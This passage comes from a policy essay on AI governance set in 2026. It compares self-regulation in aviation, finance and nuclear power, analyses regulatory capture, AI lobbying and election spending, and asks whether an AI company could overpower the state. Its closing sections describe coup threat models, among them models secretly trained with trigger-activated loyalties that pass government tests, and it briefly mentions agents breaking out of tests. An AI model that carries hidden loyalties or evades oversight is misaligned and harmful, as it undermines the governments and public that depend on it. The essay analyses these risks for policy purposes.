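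This dependence on the SEC is also a weakness when the SEC shrinks. In 2025, SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw said in *Remarks by Commissioner Crenshaw Before SEC Speaks* that the agency had lost nearly 15 per cent of its staff through retirements, resignations and fear of random firings. An administration can therefore loosen control of a private regulator by shrinking the SEC, without changing any rules.

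In September 2026, the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published an essay titled *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. The official inquiry into the 2008 crisis blamed a growing belief that financial firms could police themselves, which Alan Greenspan had championed as chairman of the Federal Reserve. That is strong evidence against leaving firms alone, but it bears less directly on FINRA, because much of the damage came from mortgage lenders, banks and derivatives that FINRA did not supervise. A FINRA for AI also wouldn't have to replace the broader framework the essay calls for, since it could cover dangerous capabilities while other laws covered everything else.

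In September 2025, the conservative Washington Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA that called organisations like it an "administrative state inside the administrative state". A year later, the Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defended the same kind of organisation for AI, arguing that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking.

FINRA's defenders also respond to the worry about capture. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that capture threatens every kind of regulation, including the present one. Technology companies already lobby over AI policy out of public view, and a supervised body would give the government and outsiders a formal place in the process. This is a fair argument against doing nothing, but it is less convincing against a well-funded agency, because companies can both sit on a private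 body's board and lobby the agency that supervises it.

### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

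About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other utilities. The team watches the operators work, looks at maintenance and talks to managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year the chief executives meet in private and learn how the plants scored, so an executive whose plant did badly hears about it in front of peers whose plants did better. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

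The government delegated very little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes, but it kept its own inspectors and its power to license plants and shut them down. INPO appears to have needed that power at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, which it had criticised privately for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's board that its managers were to blame, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

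Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, attributes its influence partly to the operators' fear, after Three Mile Island, that another bad accident at any plant could bring all of them down. The operators were also unusually free to help each other because most were local monopolies. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by showing one in Illinois how to maintain a pump. Rees also thinks that they took INPO seriously because a much less friendly regulator stood behind it.

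American reactors produced under 60 per cent of their possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO achieved, since the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, counts nuclear energy in *Slippery slop* among the technologies that democratic government regulated successfully, and uses it to argue against letting AI companies police themselves. Peach Bottom gives her some support, but it also shows a private body adding something the NRC could not, a judgment of the managers by people who did the same job.

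INPO's frankness depends on secrecy. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep INPO's reports from the public, because the industry supplied them voluntarily and might stop if they were released. People who live near a plant can't find out its INPO grade. They can read the NRC's own inspection reports, so the secrecy does less harm than it would if INPO were the only inspector.

Inspections by both INPO and the NRC missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had let the owner postpone the check that found the hole.

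The oil industry has tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar safety institute for offshore drilling. It warned that oil companies compete much more than nuclear utilities, and that their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, was poorly suited to the job because it lobbied for the industry. In 2011, the industry set up its new safety centre inside that association.

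### The conditions, applied to AI

The three records suggest five conditions that made self-policing more trustworthy.

| Condition | Boeing's delegates | FINRA | INPO | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The examiner does not depend on the company examined | No | Yes | Mostly | No, since companies run or hire their own |
| No company can stay out | Covers one company | Yes | Yes, in practice | No |
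| A public agency can look for itself and stop the company | Had the power, lacked the staff | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Companies lose more than they gain when a rival fails | Does not apply | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Small failures are frequent and informative | Partly | Yes, through complaints | Yes | Frequent, but hard to interpret |

The White House Accord, with its internal checking teams, comes closest to Boeing's arrangement on the first condition. Boeing's delegates at least had a federal agency to report to, and they still kept quiet when no rule required them to speak up. The Accord's committees of independent directors may do better than Boeing's managers did, but they get their information from the same internal staff.

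Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, though every major frontier developer except xAI belongs, according to Lawfare. No statute made nuclear utilities join INPO either, but an operator that left would have lost its insurance. No insurer has that power over AI developers.

The third condition is what the nuclear and financial cases most clearly share. The US government did stop Anthropic in June 2026, but with a law written for other purposes. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress create an expert agency instead. An INPO for AI would have no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors to back it up. Legal powers alone are not enough, however. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX at any time, but it had too few people who understood the part that mattered.

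The hardest thing to judge about AI developers is how much danger they share. One developer's disaster might well bring harsh rules on all of them, and City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that public hostility to AI already gives the companies an urgent reason to cooperate. It still calls cooperation the biggest hurdle, because the industry is built for competition. The nuclear utilities did not have this problem. When the NRC shut Peach Bottom, neighbouring utilities did not gain its owner's customers, whereas a developer whose model goes offline can lose customers to a rival the same day. A developer can therefore gain as well as lose from a competitor's safety problems, and being frank about its own would give competitors useful information. Nuclear operators were also reacting to an accident they had just seen, while most of what AI developers fear from each other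 has not happened yet.

AI does produce plenty of small failures. Users get around models' safeguards every day, and agents sometimes break out of the tests developers build for them. A body like INPO could count these failures and compare companies, but the counts would be harder to interpret than counts of unplanned reactor shutdowns. A shutdown meant much the same thing in 1995 as in 1985, and operators knew which kinds came before serious trouble. Nobody knows whether a developer with 50 reported escapes is more dangerous than one with five, or only more honest. If the count affected premiums or reputations, developers would learn to report fewer.

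## How companies come to steer the officials who oversee them

An agency that can inspect a company and stop it protects the public only if its officials want to use those powers. The FAA had both powers over Boeing and still deferred to the company, and the investigations did not blame bribery. Economists have two main explanations of how an industry can steer its regulator without bribery. One is based on which groups organise to influence the regulator, and the other on who holds the information the regulator needs.

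### Small groups with much at stake

In 1962 the economist George Stigler and his colleague Claire Friedland studied the regulation of electricity companies and found no evidence that it had lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022). Stigler then took up the question of whom regulation does help in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018).

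Stigler treated regulation as something that politicians supply and interest groups demand. Suppose a rule would raise the price of AI services by $3 a year for each of 150 million people and bring five developers $90 million each. The public would lose $450 million in total, as much as the developers would gain. But each developer could sensibly spend millions to get the rule passed, while most customers would never hear of it and hardly any would write to Congress over $3.

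Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where many farmers used trucks, and lower where trucks threatened the railways' short-haul business.

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson applies the argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, so he prefers to rely on general laws about fraud, injury and contract. That would remove the rules that companies could capture. It would also suit a company that mainly wants no rules, and an industry can gain as much from blocking a regulation as from writing one.

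AI fits half of Stigler's theory very well, because a handful of developers have billions of dollars at stake, but it fits the other half less well, because the public is paying attention. On election day in November 2026, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But few of those voters will follow an argument about which biology test a model has to pass, and Stigler's theory predicts that companies will do best in arguments the public doesn't follow.

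### Buying an official with facts

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), models a legislature, an agency and a monopoly. Only the monopoly always knows its own costs. The agency sometimes discovers them and can either report what it found or keep quiet, but it cannot invent a finding. The legislature knows only what the agency reports.

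The same reasoning applies to a developer that knows its model is dangerous. Suppose the company gains R if the agency keeps quiet, and each dollar it spends on favours is worth k dollars to the official. Cash bribes are illegal, so the company has to use less efficient rewards, such as a well-paid job two years later, and k is well below 1. The company can offer the official a favour worth up to k × R. To keep the official honest, the legislature has to make reporting worth at least that much.

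If an official's silence would save the company $200 million, and each dollar of favours is worth five cents to the official, the legislature would have to offer a $10 million bonus for reporting the danger. No government pays its inspectors bonuses of that size, so it has to reduce either the value of favours to officials (k) or the value of silence to the company (R). Banning officials from taking jobs with developers lowers k. Laffont and Tirole focus on R, and find that a legislature worried about capture should reduce what the industry has to gain, even if this makes regulation less efficient. A second, independent tester would also lower R. If that tester had an 80 per cent chance of finding the same danger, the first official's silence would be worth only $40 million to the company, and its favours would be worth at most $2 million to the official.

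An agency can also drift towards the industry's view without any deal, because it depends on the industry for information. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) lists this dependence as one way that regulators are captured, along with campaign money and friendships between regulators and the people they regulate. It adds that several private regulators would give the government several sources of data. Government testers of frontier AI are especially dependent because they have mostly relied on developers to give them access to models voluntarily. An agency that published a damning report might get the next model later, or with less documentation, and its staff would know this without being threatened.

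### What policy experts saw

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024: two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four at European think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

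| Channel | Interviews that named it, of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and measures officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous founders and to engineers |
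| Media capture | 7 | Shaping the coverage that officials read |

Interviewees named donations and gifts as important at the time in only four interviews. A company can set the agenda by, for example, running a workshop for officials on which harms from AI matter most, or by publishing its own safety policy before any law exists, so that legislators start from its draft. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows more of them and can always produce new ones.

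Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors.

The counts show which channels these people considered important, but not how often companies used each one or whether it worked. Excluding the companies' current staff probably made the interviews franker, but it also left out anyone who could say what the companies meant to achieve. The interviews also took place before the lobbying and election spending of 2026.

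### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for the same conduct, using their own list of 27 mechanisms that ranged from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences. Members of a research discussion group had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common excuse, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

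The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-picked articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and their first answers matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

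Their list is much wider than Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, which requires an industry to turn regulation away from the public interest. It includes ignoring existing laws, which is often wrong but does not steer a regulator. It also includes governments adopting the industry's way of describing a problem. An official who says that rules could slow useful medical research would count whether they were repeating a lobbyist or had been persuaded by the evidence. The list is therefore useful for deciding where to investigate, but it is a poor measure of how much capture has occurred.

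### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the total at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, but Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that Nvidia used a different legal definition of lobbying from the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic, which used the same definition, together spent $3.64 million, up from the $3.17 million that Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported for the previous quarter.

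Older companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*).

These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Part of Stigler's point is that influence over a rule can cost far less than the rule is worth. The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not its positions, so a company that wanted a stricter law could file the same form as one that wanted to block it. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and children's online safety. POGO notes that the companies disagree about regulation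 and that some favour more oversight.

### Election money

The disagreement was public in the 2026 midterm elections, when two networks of political committees funded by AI money opposed each other.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investor Marc Andreessen |
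| Spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| On Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time |

These are NDTV Profit's figures, and Public First supplied its own total. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

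The table shows that, at least for these two networks, not all the money was against regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for safer AI, had told POGO in October that all of it was.

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections. Money given to a certain winner can still buy a meeting, and it can also serve as a warning. Both networks copied a model from the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones. A legislator who watched Bores lose his primary in June might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and there would be no record of the reason.

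After the race, however, OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Some big spenders also did not get what they wanted. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, but he won, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

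Political spending is more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. A federal law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents can block one with 41 senators, while supporters need 60 senators, a majority of the House and the president. Public First may therefore achieve less than its rival, even though it spent more.

### Jobs

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company can legally reward an official with a future job. The evidence on officials moving to industry is mainly individual cases. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI start-up Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act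 that would have helped the company.

Birhane and colleagues found ten instances of this revolving door in the articles they reviewed, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, an official held a stake in a company while in office. That is a more direct conflict of interest than a later job, because the official gains as soon as the company does.

Some interviewees told Wei and colleagues that the revolving door was not yet a major problem. Others expected it to become one once there were rules to interpret, because companies would compete to hire the people who wrote them. The founders of SAFA, the developers' planned standards body, have already approached a former White House AI adviser to run it.

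People who move between AI companies and government also bring knowledge that governments badly need. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise were somewhat less likely to propose the most extreme rules. If a company paid for the expert, this could be a sign of capture, but the expert may also have noticed that the extreme rules were badly designed. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments and civil society develop their own technical expertise, with independent funding, which would rule out capture through company funding in many cases.

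### Are calls for regulation a way to shut out rivals?

A few days after Amodei called for a slowdown and an antitrust waiver in September 2026, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules behind a waiver.

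The White House Accord gives this charge some support. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that its six signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so signing required almost nothing new of them. If Congress turned the Accord into law, as the signatories suggested it might, the six would comply on the first day and every other company would have to set these up. Two and a half years earlier, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that large companies might want the law to copy their existing practices so that competitors had to match them.

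Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company earning $10 billion, and 20 per cent at one earning $100 million. But most of the plans, including Hassabis's and the FRONTIER Act, exempt small companies. A challenger that spends $400 million a year, just enough to require yearly audits under the act, could pay $5 million for one without much strain. Another interviewee said the idea of regulatory barriers hardly applies to an industry with billion-dollar training runs.

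That last point may weaken with time. Ferguson said in the summer that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, which he considered good for competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. Lower costs would also make a legal barrier more valuable to the leading companies, because cost would do less to keep competitors out.

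Developers that publish their models have a stronger complaint, and money cannot solve it. They cannot monitor what people do with a published model on their own computers, or take the model back. If Congress made the Accord's promise to monitor models in use a condition of release, even a careful developer might have to stop publishing its models altogether. That would remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competition. It might still be the right rule for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since nobody could recall the model once it was published. Such a rule may be a barrier to rivals or a safeguard, depending on how dangerous the models are, and the leading companies have the best information about that.

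In October 2025 Amodei answered a similar accusation from David Sacks. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In 2026 he defended the waiver by citing the danger from AI agents, which he predicted might be able to shut down the internet within six months. OpenAI saw no need for a waiver, and several antitrust experts agreed that existing law already allowed rivals to cooperate against catastrophic risks.

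In 2026, the companies did not appear to be campaigning together to keep others out. Meta and Nvidia opposed an industry regulator. OpenAI's president funded the network that fought stricter laws, while Anthropic's chief executive funded its opponent. The Accord is not binding, so it cannot exclude anyone. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, safety advocates complained that it was too weak.

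There is better evidence for a narrower charge, that companies that help write the rules tend to propose what they already do. The resulting law would require little change from the leading developers but could still be expensive for those behind them. Critics who fear weak regulation and critics who fear barriers to entry may therefore be describing the same law. The remedy would be to base each requirement on how dangerous the model is and let people outside the leading companies decide what precautions that danger requires.

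### When officials set the price

Officials can start the bargaining too. A politician can threaten an industry with a costly measure and collect something for dropping it, which the legal scholar Fred McChesney called rent extraction. Suppose an investigation would cost a developer $300 million in fines and delays. The company would gain by ending it with any favour that cost less, such as a donation, praise for the president at a public event, or a change in how its chatbot answers questions about him. Changing the chatbot's answers would cost the company little and be hard for outsiders to notice.

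Technology companies have reasons to please the Trump administration. Birhane and colleagues report that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1 million in support of Trump. They also cite findings by the watchdog group Public Citizen that his administration had halted or dropped hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing, including an inquiry into Meta's use of people's financial data. The administration may have traded leniency for support, or it may have dropped the cases because it dislikes regulation. Comparing how it treated donors and similar companies that gave nothing would help to distinguish these explanations.

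Such trades would be harder if the agency were independent of the president, but the FTC has lost much of its independence. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Democrats criticised Trump for firing the agency's Democratic commissioners and questioned its Republican leaders about their commitment to independent enforcement, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. That autumn, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy. It had good reason to investigate, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. But when the president can dismiss the leaders of the agency investigating a company, the company has a reason to please him, even if nobody asks it to.

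No evidence has emerged that either company traded anything. According to AI Central, the FTC disclosed the inquiry on 30 September, the day after both companies signed the Accord, which is slight evidence against a bargain. Officials can also punish a company that displeases them, and courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's action against Anthropic.

Dickinson counts biased enforcement among the hidden drawbacks of new technology laws. The risk depends partly on how a law is drafted. An official who may suspend "unsafe" models has much more discretion to trade for money or favors than one who may suspend only models that fail a published test and must give reasons that a court can review.

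### Telling capture from honest agreement

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, capture requires both a policy against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. Both are hard to prove. An official who agrees with a company may simply think it is right. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also gave 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the other goals ranged from innovation to community empowerment. People who disagree about the goals will also disagree about whether a policy is against the public interest.

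Suppose a future agency supervises every model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, then raises the threshold to 10²⁷ after six meetings with developers. Industry lobbyists sought a similar change while the EU was writing its AI Act. If the agency had tested a dozen models between the two thresholds, found them harmless and published the results, the developers were probably right and the meetings did no harm. If it published no analysis, copied its reasons from a company's memo and exempted only the companies that had asked, regulatory capture would be the better explanation.

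The order of events also helps show whether a company influenced an official. If an official favoured the higher threshold before any lobbyist made contact, the lobbyists did not persuade them, though the company may have helped to get them appointed. A change of position after a job offer gives more reason to suspect influence than a change after new test results. Outsiders can check the order only if the agency keeps records of its meetings and drafts.

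Another test is whether a company asks for the same things in private as in public. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If a developer calls for mandatory testing in speeches while its lobbyists ask senators to delete the testing clause, the speeches are poor evidence of what it wants. If it asks in private for a rule that would delay its own next model, it is more likely to be sincere. Congress could expose the difference by requiring companies to attach the wording they proposed to their lobbying filings.

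## Whether an AI company could become more powerful than the state

A company that steers its regulator still depends on the government, because the rules it wants have no effect unless officials enforce them. A company more powerful than the state could ignore its regulator or replace it. No AI developer could do either in the United States in December 2026. Whether one could later depends on which kinds of power developers gain.

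Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the likelihood of getting one's way despite resistance. They object to treating power between companies and states as zero-sum, because a state can strengthen a company with subsidies and a company can strengthen a state with surveillance tools. A developer can also be much more powerful than a government in one respect and much less powerful in another.

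### Five kinds of power

A state has legal authority over everyone in its territory, whereas a developer can bind only people who accept its terms, unless a government gives it more authority, as Texas did with Starbase. In 2021 Nevada's governor proposed letting technology companies set taxes and run their own courts and school districts if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. He soon backed down, according to *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025).

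The gap in physical force is even wider. The United States has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, and no AI developer has an army. A model that can break into computer systems is a kind of weapon, and Anthropic had one before almost anyone else. A developer could use such a model to shut down a ministry's computers, but not to arrest the minister or occupy the building.

A company's money is harder to compare with a state's. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a CNBC interviewer put the company's value at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A company cannot spend its market value, and by the next morning the shares had fallen about a fifth from their opening price. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The federal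 government collects more than 100 times as much.

The US government spends little of its budget on AI research. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares the roughly $3.3 billion the government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The private total is about 33 times as large, although the figures cover different years and the government's excludes defence research. The government could afford to match the private investment, but it would have more trouble assembling the researchers, the chips and an organisation able to use them.

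Developers also know more about AI than the government does, since they learn what a new model can do before any official. But the government has information that developers lack. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks the models Anthropic supplies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Governments and AI companies depend on each other. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that until recently Anthropic had provided the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies in classified systems. Developers need permits, imported chips, courts that enforce their contracts and a great deal of electricity. Singh and Reuel point out that a state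 can restore its control over a company by cutting its data centres off from the grid, or just by threatening to.

Most other countries are in a weaker position than the United States. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. If Estonia's tax office ran on an American model and the developer withdrew it, Estonia could not seize the servers in Texas, but Washington could. Washington could also order the developer to withdraw the model, as it showed in June when its export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. So a developer may have more power than Estonia mainly because the US government allows it to.

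### The company that ruled Bengal

The English East India Company became more powerful than a state. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For most of its first 150 years it was a trading business with a few fortified ports. Later charters let it raise troops, make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and run courts, because the government in London was too far away to do these things for it. A letter to India and its reply could take a year or more.

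In 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded the company's troops, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 men and faced an army many times larger, most of which never fought. One of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to betray his ruler in return for the throne, and Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot.

After the East India Company won another victory in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the right in August 1765 to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. This let the company pay soldiers from taxes and use the soldiers to protect and extend its territory. By the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

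The company's officials became rich much faster than the company did. It paid junior clerks £5 a year and let its staff trade on their own account. Clive took £234,000 from Mir Jafar after Plassey, and a parliamentary committee later counted more than £2 million in "presents" to the company's men in Bengal between 1757 and 1765. These men had the monopoly and discretion in Klitgaard's formula, and their superiors were half a world away. The company kept demanding taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed millions. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, reported that the company had collected more in 1771 than in the year before the famine.

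Even so, the company ran out of money. Shareholders had expected the taxes of Bengal to make them rich, and the directors raised the dividend to 12.5 per cent while military costs and private profiteering used up the income. A banking crisis in 1772 left the company unable to pay its debts. The British government lent it £1.4 million in 1773, restricted its dividend until it repaid the loan, and passed the Regulating Act. The act appointed a governor-general and council, set up a royal court in Calcutta, banned officials from accepting presents, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about taxes and government in India.

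Parliament tightened its control in stages. In 1784 it put a government board over the company's political business. It ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the company's remaining trade in 1833. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

The East India Company became stronger than Bengal, which it conquered, but never stronger than Britain, which chartered it. Its charter gave it the power to make war, distance freed it from supervision, Indian allies and soldiers did much of the fighting, and Bengal's taxes gave it an independent income. But it always depended on the British government, which could refuse to renew its charter or to lend it money. Even so, Parliament took sixteen years after the Battle of Plassey to pass the Regulating Act, partly because many of its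 members owned company shares. The end of company rule did not free the people of Bengal, since they had no vote in Britain.

| | East India Company, about 1770 | Leading US AI developer, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Could make war, hold courts and tax Bengal | Contracts with its customers |
| Force | Its own army | No army, but models that can attack computers |
| Money | Taxes and trade | Sales and investment |
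| Information | London learned of events months later | Knows its new models before officials do |
| Dependence | Needed its charter and, in 1773, a public loan | Needs electricity, chips and courts; some agencies rely on its models |

Another difference, according to Atal and colleagues, is that the colonial companies kept armies, whereas today's technology billionaires use the state's power to get what they want, through donations and allies in office. In the same collection, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that rivalry with China has let governments make demands on technology companies that once seemed independent of national politics. A company and a government can each have power over the other. SpaceX, for example, depends heavily on government contracts, and its founder has had unusual influence over the government that awards them.

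### A lead that a government cannot match

Robert Clive needed Mir Jafar and the bankers to take power in Bengal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that anyone seizing power needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, all of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a very small group might take power even in an established democracy. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A few people could have sole access to extremely capable AI, leaders could replace their staff with AI that obeys only them, or developers could hide loyalties in the models they supply.

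One company could gain sole access to the most capable AI by using AI to do AI research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its newest model makes research go five times as fast. In the six months before the rival catches up with that model, the leader makes as much progress as would previously have taken two and a half years. If each new model speeds up research further, the gap keeps growing. The leader might then have abilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy that no government could match, and officials might not know this if the company kept its best model for internal use.

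A company with a lead in software would still need factories, robots and weapons, which take time to build and are hard to hide. During that time a rival could catch up, an employee could reveal the plan, or the government could cut off the company's electricity. These obstacles are greatest while soldiers still control the weapons. Once armed forces use large numbers of autonomous weapons, a group that could hack them would not have to build its own. Davidson and colleagues treat this as one of the main routes to a coup. The company would also have to keep its lead, and competitors now usually match a new model within months.

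### Agencies that run on a company's model

A company could gain influence over the state by doing the state's work. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. According to staff who attended a demonstration, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing.

Officials would still review and sign the rules, so Google would not be making them. But whoever writes the first draft decides what it leaves out, and a reviewer with 20 minutes may not notice. The department also regulates driverless cars, and Google's parent company owns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. There is no sign that Gemini has favoured Waymo. To check, the department could have a rival's model draft the same rule and compare the two drafts.

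The longer-term danger is that the agency loses the staff who know how to do the work. Suppose it has 1,000 people who can write rules and cuts them to 100 over five years because the model does most of the drafting. If the developer then triples its price or withdraws the model, the agency cannot rehire 900 experts in a month. Officials deciding whether to investigate the developer would know this, so the developer would not have to threaten them.

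The obvious way for a government to avoid depending on one AI company is to use several, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for critical systems. The Pentagon's experience suggests this works. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products and had eight other suppliers for its classified systems within about two months. But switching may have been easier because the military had used Claude only since 2024 and its staff still remembered how they had worked without it.

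### Models loyal to a company's leaders

Replacing officials with AI would also remove people who can refuse orders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own consciences, can go to prison for obeying illegal orders, and care what others will think of them later. An AI system built to be obedient would have none of these reasons to refuse, and one system could eventually do the work of whole departments.

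That argument is mainly about presidents, but hidden loyalties would give a developer's leaders similar power. The head of a company could have a few engineers train a model to behave normally until it encountered a particular signal or situation. The model would pass the government's tests, and agencies and armed forces would install copies. If the company also used the model to help train its successor, the loyalty could be passed on. When the signal or situation arose, the copies would act together.

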